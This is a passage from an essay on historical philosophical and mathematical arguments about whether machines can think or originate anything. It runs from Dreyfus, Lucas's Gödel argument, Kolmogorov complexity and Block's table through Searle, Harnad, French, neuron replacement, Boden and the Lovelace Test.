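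According to Good, some of those proofs were better than anything the programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. School proofs usually add a line down the middle of the triangle. The machine instead compared the triangle AOB, in which OA equals OB, with the same triangle read the other way round, as BOA. Side OA equals side OB, side OB equals side OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the triangles match and the angles at A and B are equal.

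Dreyfus quoted a reviewer who claimed that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, then pointed out that Pappus had announced it in about AD 300. This undermines the claim that the machine made a discovery for mathematics, but not Good's claim, which concerned only what the programmers would have thought of, because a proof published centuries earlier could still be new to them.

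Good also suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgement" when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He expected this to happen in machines that learn by reinforcement (from rewards and punishments). The suggestion describes fairly well how people talk, but it makes judgement depend on what the designers know. A poorly documented payroll program would also count as making judgements, and would no longer count once somebody understood its code, even if the program itself had not changed.

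### Dreyfus and skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much human skill does not consist of following rules, so nobody can put it into a program. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he named three things people do that, he said, programs can only replace with something cruder.

People have what he called fringe consciousness. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices where to look, whereas a program searches through alternatives. People also distinguish the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, while a program relies on trial and error. People can tolerate ambiguity too. Someone who hears "the bank is closed" while holding a cheque understands "bank" without going through its meanings, but a program has to list them and eliminate all but one.

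Dreyfus thought that a programmer who tried to deal with ambiguity by adding rules about context would never finish. Almost any fact might be relevant to what a sentence means, so the program would need a rule for selecting the relevant facts, and applying that rule would again depend on the situation. He also thought the problem was circular, because people use the facts to recognise what kind of situation they are in, and use the situation to decide what the facts mean.

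He supported the argument with the record of the previous ten years, in which he found early success followed by stagnation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, with disappointing results. This record was fair grounds for criticizing the forecasts but weak evidence of a permanent limit, since a decade of failure by hand-written programs could also mean that the programmers had not yet found the right method.

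The main argument is that nobody can program a computer to have certain skills, because programming a skill requires someone to state its rules, and these skills do not rest on rules that people can state.

Even people who built programs provided good evidence for the first step. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that the basis on which a person classifies what they see is often "too complex to be specified explicitly". Samuel, similarly, could not program some of the concepts that expert checkers players seemed to use, because he could not define them.

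The argument fails at its second step, although many people at the time accepted it. Burck himself added that the researcher must specify the basis anyway to simulate the behaviour. In Samuel's program, however, nobody specified how important mobility was relative to the centre. Samuel wrote a rule for changing the weights, and the program arrived at their values by playing. The designer of a learned system must be able to write down how it will learn and how to recognise success, which can be much easier than writing down the skill.

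Dreyfus had reason not to be troubled by Samuel's program. It learned how to weigh features, but people still had to supply them, and Samuel admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. So in 1965 learning had not yet solved the problem that mattered most to Dreyfus, which was noticing what is relevant. Later systems learned both the features and their weights from data, and some far surpassed their designers.

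Turing had distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", which a person can know and obey, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body reacts whether or not anyone knows them. A skilled driver may have no rules of conduct for judging a gap in the traffic, while the driver's brain still follows laws of behaviour. A defender of Dreyfus who argued that a learned system follows rules in every step of its arithmetic, whereas human skill follows none, would be confusing the two. To show that no digital computer could match the driver, Dreyfus would need to show that no computable law describes the driver's behaviour, and difficulty in stating the rules is not evidence of that.

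He also wrote that real progress would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing prototype. This conclusion was narrower than the claim that machines cannot think.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to establish a limit on machines that no programming or teaching could remove. His 1961 paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel* relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

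A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

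Lucas's argument has five steps:

1. The arithmetical statements that a given machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, G is not among those theorems.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that this machine cannot, and the mathematician's mind is not this machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

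This resembles the information reading of the input-bound claim, with the axioms and rules as the input. A machine can never get beyond what follows from them, though a person supposedly can. Adding G as a new axiom does not help the machine, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas would point to that one instead.

The first step is reasonable for a machine that works alone from a fixed program. If a machine also learns from teachers and books, its statements depend on what it learns from them, and F has to include all of that. The second step is Gödel's theorem, and most of the problems are in the third step.

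Gödel proved that if F is consistent, then G is true. A machine that works within an ordinary system of arithmetic can prove this conditional too. To assert G, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy when F is a small and familiar system, but Lucas needs this for a system that is supposed to contain everything the mathematician could ever prove. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. So if the mathematician were such a system, they could not prove its consistency, which the argument requires. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument.

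Lucas answered that people may reasonably regard themselves as consistent without proving it. He argued that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. That attitude is sensible, but a machine could behave in much the same way. It could keep one list of statements it had proved and another of statements it trusted without proof, and the second list could include the statement that the first is consistent.

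It is also doubtful that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege, a very careful logician, built a theory of arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. A machine that made mistakes and usually corrected them could, like people, assert the sentence G along with many other statements. Turing had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

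Turing had answered most of Lucas's case in 1950, eleven years before Lucas published it. He agreed that for any particular machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly, but objected that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that someone who catches one machine in an error has triumphed over only that machine. This bears on Lucas's fifth step, because even if for every machine some person could find a question it fails, there may be no one person who could do so for every machine.

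C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with a sentence that says, roughly, that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes from this that he is unable to think. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning could establish at most that, if a person is a machine, that person cannot work out which machine. This weaker conclusion survives the objections fairly well.

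The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considered procedures for establishing that a calculation will never stop. If people know that such a procedure is sound (never wrong), they can use it to construct a calculation that they can see never stops, although the procedure fails to show this. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not using a procedure they could know to be sound, and he also argued that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Mathematicians might still be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they could not know to be sound, but Penrose gave further arguments against both possibilities. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming that people know themselves to be sound leads to a contradiction even if they are not machines, so the contradiction cannot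 count against machines in particular.

Even a successful version would give little help to a judge in Turing's game. The judge would need the machine's complete program to construct G, and the sentence would be far too long for the human player to follow either.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Lucas asked what follows from a set of axioms. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure how much information a program supplies. This measure gives an exact form to the information reading of the claim that programs are bounded by their inputs.

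In a programming language where every program is a string of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and stops, with no other input. Changing the language changes K(s) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator, whose length is the same for every string.

A string of a million bits that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The first 10,000 primes come to nearly 49,000 digits, but the ten-line program given earlier, which is about 200 characters long, would print them all if it printed each prime as it found it. By contrast, almost certainly no program that prints the record of a million coin tosses is much shorter than one that simply quotes the record.

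It takes only counting to see that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than ten bits, somebody needs a program of at most n − 11 bits. The number of bit strings of that length or less, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ of the 2ⁿ strings, or less than 1 in 1,024, can be shortened this much. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings and at most 1,023 programs short enough. Better programming cannot overcome this limit, because there are too few short programs.

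On this measure, the claim that programs are bounded by their inputs is very nearly a theorem. If a program of p bits, given an input of q bits, prints s, then joining the program and the input gives a single program that prints s. The complexity of s, K(s), is therefore at most p + q, plus a small overhead for marking where the program ends and the input begins.

The result applies to Samuel's learning program. If Alpha and Beta play each other for a thousand games without intervention, the program and the number 1,000 determine the final weights, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is barely greater than that of the program Samuel began with. In this sense he was right that nothing came out that had not been put in. But the program would play much better at the end than at the start, so a limit on Kolmogorov complexity is not a limit on skill.

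The measure also differs from what most people mean by new information, in ways that matter here. It rates random noise above any theorem or symphony of the same length, since noise has no pattern that a program could use. And it takes no account of time. A program that would need a billion years to print its answer counts the same as one that finishes in a second. (Researchers have since proposed measures for observers with limited computing power.)

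A collection can be very simple to describe even when nearly everything in it is complex. A program of a few lines can print every string of a million bits, one after another. The printout would include every short novel that anyone could write, but nobody would credit the programmer with writing them. To pick out one of the novels, a reader would have to specify its place in the list, and for most strings that takes about a million bits.

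### Chaitin's theorem

Anyone can show that a string has low complexity by producing a short program that outputs it. Showing that its complexity is high requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop. In 1974 Chaitin proved that for any formal system F that proves no falsehoods, there is a number L such that F cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

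The proof uses a program that goes through all of F's proofs in order, looking for one that shows some string has complexity greater than m. When it finds one, it prints the string and stops. Suppose this program, including F's axioms and rules, takes up 10,000 bits apart from the number m, and let m be 20,000. Writing 20,000 in binary takes 15 bits, so the whole program is 10,015 bits long.

If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would print a string, even though F had proved that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer could print it. F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, the search never succeeds, and F does not prove that any specific string has complexity greater than 20,000 bits.

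By the counting argument, more than 99.9% of 20,011-bit strings have a complexity above 20,000, yet F cannot prove this for any of them.

Chaitin's theorem limits only proofs that particular strings have high complexity. A formal system can still prove statements more complex than its axioms. For example, if s is a string of a million random bits, any ordinary system proves that s equals s, and this statement is about as complex as s. Chaitin hoped to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. Readers have sometimes mistakenly taken this to mean that a system can prove nothing more complex than its axioms, which would be a strong version of the input-bound claim. Panu Raatikainen argued in 1998 that L does not even measure how strong F is, because L depends on how the programming language encodes things, and a stronger system can have the same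 limit as a weaker one.

So the theorem does not limit how well a program can play checkers or how many useful facts it can derive. It also gives people no advantage over machines, because a mathematician who argues from agreed axioms faces the same limit. The mathematician can easily produce a string with complexity greater than L by tossing a coin often enough, and the machine can do so with a source of random bits. Both can calculate that the string's complexity almost certainly exceeds L, but neither can prove from the axioms of F that it does.

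## What outward likeness leaves out, 1980 to 1991

Neither Gödel's theorem nor Chaitin's prevents a program from holding a conversation. In the 1980s some philosophers asked whether a machine's ability to converse exactly as a person does would show that it thinks. Ned Block and John Searle said it would not, but they disagreed about what would be missing.

### Block's stored table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, began with the weaknesses of human judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Anyone who mentioned their father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style gives it away. Block thought that whether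 a machine thinks could not depend on how gullible its questioner is, so he removed the judge from Turing's idea. In his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence. He wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A very large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until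 the hour is up.

The list would be enormous. Suppose that the keyboard has 30 symbols and that a conversation is only 1,000 characters long, about the length of a long paragraph. There are 30 choices for each character, so the number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × 1.4771) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Most of these are gibberish. But even if the judge always typed sensible text, and grammar and meaning left only two possibilities per character on average, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block considered an estimate for a full hour, with 100 sentences and 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He also described a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, it still has to cover 30⁵⁰⁰ sequences, which is more than 10⁷³⁸.

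Block answered the objection that an impossible machine can teach us nothing about possible ones by saying that his machine only had to be possible in principle. Defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly makes a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable case of the capacity without the intelligence refutes it, even if physics rules the case out. He added that physics might not rule it out everywhere, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible and so able to store any amount of text in a small space. He also thought that a smaller table with a restricted vocabulary and some of ELIZA's tricks might be practical for short tests.

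Block's answer succeeds against the definition, but it weakens conversation as evidence much less. After an hour of varied and sensible conversation, a judge can be confident that the machine is not a complete table of replies, because nobody could build one. The machine must use a more compact method, and Block's example does not show that such a method would lack intelligence. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without an explosive growth in the work required. Block responded that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the machine. He was right, but the concession barely weakens the case for the test, since a judge can often tell from the size of the task alone that the machine meets the condition.

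Block's table is also the purest case of a system limited to what its makers supplied, because someone on the team thought of every reply in advance, including any clever pun. Even here, the input-bound claim is open to doubt if it is read as a claim about performance. The writers could spend weeks on a reply that the machine delivers in seconds, so the machine might converse better than any of them.

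Block refused to extend this verdict to every machine that people design. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however much the parents did to produce it. He added in a note that a table that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one written by people. His objection was therefore to the very simple way the table produces its replies, not to the human origin of its contents. Anyone who uses the table to support the claim that programs are bounded by their inputs needs a separate argument that other programs resemble it.

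### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued for the stronger conclusion that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he hands out symbols that, unknown to him, answer questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese just by running the program either. Its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for handling them but they are not about anything. In his view, any meaning in the output is in the minds of the people who write the program or read the answers.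 This resembles the authorship reading, except that it is about meaning instead of credit.

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of this and work outdoors, so that no part of the system was outside him, and still not understand a word. But even if the man does not understand, something going on inside him might still amount to understanding. Searle's stronger point was that defenders of the systems reply have no reason to credit the system with understanding except that it gives the right answers by means of a program, and whether that reason is good enough is what is in dispute. The thought experiment therefore shows that people can reasonably doubt a program's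 understanding, but it does not prove that the program has none.

### Harnad's total Turing test

Harnad accepted Searle's argument against a test that uses only words, and looked for a test that the argument would not defeat. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed the total Turing test, in which a robot has to do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot tell from the real thing. He compared a machine that has only words to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, who finds each meaningless string defined only by other meaningless strings. Some of the words have to be connected to things by something other than definitions, and Harnad thought that seeing and handling things provided the connection. He also doubted that a machine without these abilities could even keep up a lifelong correspondence.

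Searle had already considered a robot. He imagined himself inside it, receiving Chinese symbols from its camera and sending out others that move its limbs, and he still understood nothing. Harnad applied the thought experiment to seeing instead of understanding. If Searle gets only the camera's output, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see proves nothing about the robot. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the objects himself, he does see. This is a good defence of robots, but it does not support the view Searle was attacking, that the right program is sufficient, because on Harnad's account the sensors are part of what makes the difference.

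The total test is more vulnerable to Block's argument. Block pointed out that an intelligent being could have senses that distinguish only a finite number of patterns in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, list every sequence of patterns with a suitable movement for each, and build a robot that behaves like a person by looking up its movements in the list. Harnad could accept this, since he did not claim that any test proves that a mind is present. He argued that people rely on much the same test when they assume that their neighbours have minds.

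Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objected that if behaviour never gives even probable grounds for attributing thought, it is unclear why a test that demands more behaviour should be better. Harnad's strongest reason for preferring the total test does not depend on behaviour being evidence of thought. A model that only has to play chess could work in countless ways that have nothing to do with how people play, and each further ability it has to reproduce eliminates some of them. So the total test is a sensible target for scientists who want to explain human abilities, whether or not it detects minds.

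The full ladder of tests that Harnad set out in 2001 has five grades:

| Grade | What the machine has to match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in writing, over a lifetime |
| T3 | Everything a person can do, with the body as well as in words (the total Turing test) |
| T4 | The fine detail of what happens inside a person as well |
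| T5 | Everything about a person that any observation could reveal |

The lower-case t stands for "toy". Harnad wrote that all research on modelling the mind was still at the toy level and would stay there for the foreseeable future.

### French's questions about unconscious associations

French (1990) argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that the typed test was already demanding enough, because subcognitive questions would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. He agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent.

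In French's version, the interrogator tests other people from the same culture the day before. One of her tests measures how long they take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. People recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", because they associate bread with butter. She then gives both candidates the same task and concludes that the human is the one whose times are closer to the average from the day before.

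French also offered more ordinary-looking questions, since a critic might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. The interrogator could ask the candidate to rate, out of 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers would find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal, because it suggests "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" suggests "ugly", but also "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a teddy bear, though not a glamorous film star. Questions that use only familiar words work the same way, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places or how good pens are as weapons. French argued that nobody could program in all the associations these questions draw on, especially as there is almost no limit to the words an interrogator could invent.

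The scoring has a flaw. If people's ratings typically differ from the average by two points and a machine's never differ by more than one, French's interrogator would pick the machine as the human because it is closer to the average. She could correct this by also checking whether a candidate's answers vary as much as a person's do.

Experience is also probably not the only source of these associations. People write about autumn leaves and breakfast cereal, so a program might pick up some of the associations from text. Peter Turney claimed in 2001 that a simple program could give human-like answers by searching for words that occur together in 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a reply from French's side, argued that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind because it could not take account of context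 or of how the concepts were related. It added that a clever interrogator would catch the program even if it could answer many such questions. The failure is good evidence against Turney's method, but it doesn't show how much of a human life a better method could recover from what people write.

French used his argument to criticise the test itself. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's philosophers agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters fail, and so would bats and hummingbirds. Turing had accepted that a thinking machine could lose his game in much the same way, but French thought this made the game virtually useless as a real test for intelligence.

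On this account, the machine is exposed because it lacks one input, a human life. This limits what a program can do with the input it has received, but the same limit applies to people. French's example is a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor would all be different for it. Its associations would eventually give it away, but nobody would conclude that it could not think or have ideas of its own.

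### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Cohabitation*, Harnad recalls an example that his teacher, the psychologist D. O. Hebb, used in lectures in the 1960s. A person who sees the numbers 7 and 2 will answer 9 or 5 depending on whether someone has told them to add or subtract. The instruction may have come much earlier, so something inside the person has to preserve it until the numbers appear. Harnad did not think the example was decisive, but it naturally raises the question of how a person gets from 7 and 2 to 9, and whether a machine that also produces 9 gets there in the same way.

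Pylyshyn calls a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same steps, made up of the same basic operations. His 1980 paper *Computation and cognition* starts from the premise that computers and people are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules for handling symbols. If that is right, two systems can give the same answer every time while following different rules.

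Evidence from outside can distinguish two methods of addition that give the same sums. One method starts from the larger number and counts up by ones. The other, which schools teach, adds the units, carries if necessary, and then adds the tens. Suppose that each count, column and carry is one step, and that all steps take the same time.

| Sum | Answer | Steps by counting up | Steps by columns |
|---|---|---|---|
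| 52 + 14 | 66 | 14 | 2 |
| 58 + 3 | 61 | 3 | 3 |
| 58 + 37 | 95 | 37 | 3 |

Both methods get all three sums right, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell them apart, but the times are very different. Someone who counts up takes about twelve times as long over 58 + 37 as over 58 + 3, while someone who adds in columns takes equally long over both. The person using columns is quickest on 52 + 14, because it needs no carry, while the person counting up does 58 + 3 far more quickly than 52 + 14.

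Mistakes are just as informative. A person who loses count by one will say that 58 + 3 is 60 or 62. A person who forgets to carry will say 51, and will likewise give 85 for 58 + 37. A machine that looks up sums in a stored table might take the same time over each, and one wrong entry in the table would make it get that sum wrong every time without affecting any others.

*What Is Cognitive Psychology* (Dawson, 2022) treats such comparisons as evidence for strong equivalence, under the headings of relative complexity and error. A third kind of evidence comes from intermediate states, such as the small 1 that a child writes above the tens column.

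None of this evidence is conclusive, since a programmer can add pauses and mistakes on purpose, like those of Turing's imaginary machine. Faking the times for three sums is easy, but faking them for thousands of sums that the programmer has not seen is much harder. At some point the simplest way to produce the right pauses and mistakes is to use the method that causes them. It is also unclear how much detail has to match. Two systems might both add in columns, but one might remember that 8 + 3 is 11 while the other works it out each time.

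Strong equivalence is too strict a test of whether something thinks at all, although a machine that lacks it does not think in the way that people do. Block imagined Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Psychologists on both sides then discover that Martian minds work by very different methods. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. He required only that the processing be richer than a search through a table, though he admitted that he could not say much about what that richness consists of.

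### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument for the other side starts with a human brain. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, traces it to thought experiments by Pylyshyn and two other philosophers, Savitt and Cuda. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed it in detail. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

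Suppose that a surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to the same signals from neighbouring neurons and sends out the same signals at the same moments. The rest of the brain works as before, so the person's speech and actions don't change. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, and continues until all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons are chips. At every stage the person gives the same answers as they would have with their original brain, with the same pauses and mistakes. Anyone who holds that silicon cannot think therefore has to explain at what point the person stopped thinking.

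If neurons were replaced one by one with artificial parts, the lack of an exact point at which experience stopped would not prove that it continued, just as day becomes night without an exact moment of change. Chalmers therefore considered both a sudden change and a gradual one. If experience stopped suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, someone halfway through the process would have only dim experiences while sincerely insisting that colours were as bright as ever, and nothing would be wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found it very implausible that a rational person could be so mistaken about their own experience. He concluded that experience depends entirely on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among the parts, whatever the parts are made of.

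The main objection is that the replica may keep the behaviour but lose the experience. The chips are designed to keep the person saying that nothing has changed, so these reports are no evidence that nothing has. Schwitzgebel argues that the argument is aimed at people who doubt that silicon can support experience, and that these people have no reason to trust what a half-silicon person reports. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) had raised a similar doubt about a companion argument, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon copy, and the person's experience supposedly changes each time without their noticing. Chalmers thought that this was absurd too, but Schwitzgebel replied that a person might well fail to notice a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals in both cases.

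Searle made the same kind of objection to a computer that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagined a man turning valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right answers in Chinese came out. He said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation would reproduce the formal pattern of the neurons' firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could also have this power, so his argument does not rule out a thinking brain made of chips.

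These objections show that the replacement argument is not a proof. But if the replica has lost its experience, the loss makes no difference to anything it does or says, including what it says about its inner life. No test of behaviour, including the total Turing test, could detect the loss. To deny that the replica has experiences, a sceptic would have to point to its material, and say that other people have experiences because their brains are made of the same stuff as the sceptic's own. The objections are also weaker for reasoning than for experience. A half-silicon person who adds 58 and 3 still carries the 1 and sometimes forgets to, so it is hard to see what part of the adding is missing.

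The argument gives less support to ordinary computers than it may seem to. Chalmers's principle does not imply that anyone could make such chips. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that it is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Even if the chips could be made, a brain built from them would be a network of billions of parts that affect one another directly. A single processor could calculate what each part would do, but only by working through descriptions of the parts one after another. Block considered a robot controlled by a computer of this kind, and thought it "hardly obvious" that handling descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. Replacing neurons one at a time does not show that the calculation preserves the organisation that matters, so a defender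 of the program has to argue for that separately.

But if thought did survive the replacement, the input-bound claim would be hard to defend as a claim about authorship. The designers of the chips would need to know how each neuron responds to its neighbours, and everything else would come from the person's own brain and past. If that person wrote a new song a year after the operation, it would be very odd to credit the designers with it.

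## Tests of whether a program originates anything, 1990 to 2014

That song is easy to credit to the patient, who had a life and a musical ear before the operation. A program that writes a song has no earlier life, so its designer has a better claim to the credit. From 1990, several researchers tried to say what a program would have to do to originate something, and named their questions and tests after Lovelace.

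### Boden's four questions

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought that people who quoted Lovelace against computers were confusing four questions. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, a summary of her 1990 book, listed them:

1. Can ideas from computing help people understand human creativity?
2. Could a computer appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer appear to recognise creativity?
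4. Could a computer really be creative?

She considered the first three questions scientific and answered yes to all of them. She considered the fourth philosophical, and pointed out that someone can answer no to it and yes to the others. She granted that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do. This is the causation reading of the input-bound claim, and it is not enough to answer any of the four questions.

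Boden also distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (H for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) imagines a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Boden adds that the girl would deserve less credit if an adult had encouraged her to speak figuratively and slipped some of the key ideas into the conversation.

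By this distinction, the triangle proof that impressed Good was not H-creative, because Pappus had it first. Boden denied that it was P-creative either. Pappus imagined lifting the triangle up and putting it back in its own outline, whereas the program stored a triangle as a list of three letters and found the proof by brute-force search. On her view, nobody can tell from the printed proof whether its producer was creative, because that depends on how the proof was found.

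Boden did not use any of this to argue that computers are really creative. In *State of the art* (2000) she agreed with readers who thought computers could not really be creative, "though perhaps for largely different reasons". In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) she called this a philosophical question with no clear answer.

### The Lovelace Test of 2001

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, spent years developing BRUTUS, a program that writes short stories about betrayal at universities. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007), one story fooled a British book agent in a newspaper's informal experiment, but Bringsjord thinks the program exposes the limitations of computers. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci complained that Turing's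 test encourages programmers to trick the judge, and proposed a test that depends on what the programmer can explain.

An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. A produces an output, o.
2. A produces o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

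*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version of the third condition, in which the explanation has to appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The first condition only ensures that there is something to explain, while the second excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), a programmer's blog post, quotes an example from the 2001 paper in which a robot on a car assembly line mistakenly attaches the spare tyre to the bumper, and some designers see the result as the start of a new type of car. Bringsjord and his colleagues say that nobody would credit the robot with originating the car. If a temporary hardware fault caused the mistake, the robot fails the second condition. If a programming error caused it, the robot might repeat it every time, but the programmers could find the error and explain the result, so the robot would fail the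 third condition.

The blogger asks who should get the credit instead, since the designers did not think of the new position and the programmers only made a mistake. One reasonable answer is that nobody thought of it, but the designers deserve credit for seeing its value. Similarly, Alexander Fleming did not plan the mould in his dish, but he knew how useful something that kills bacteria would be.

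The third condition matters most because it is harder for a machine to produce something its designer cannot explain afterwards than something its designer did not predict. Robert Marks, an advocate of the test, makes the same distinction in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* between results that programmers do not anticipate and results that they cannot explain afterwards. The ten-line prime program and Samuel's checkers program both fail the test. The prime program's programmer could not foresee the digits 104,729 but can explain exactly where they came from. Samuel did not know in advance what weights his program would learn, but he could have followed each change by applying his own rule.

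Bringsjord and Ferrucci paraphrased Lovelace as saying that computers originate nothing and "merely do that which we order them, via programs, to do". This paraphrase has spread further than the test. *Creativity in AI* (2024) prints it as a quotation from Lovelace, although "merely" adds a restriction that Turing had noticed was missing from her sentence.

### Riedl's objection and his replacement

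Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported a criticism of the original Lovelace Test in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). According to this criticism, no system could ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. Learning would not help, because the designer could work out what data the system needed to produce that output.

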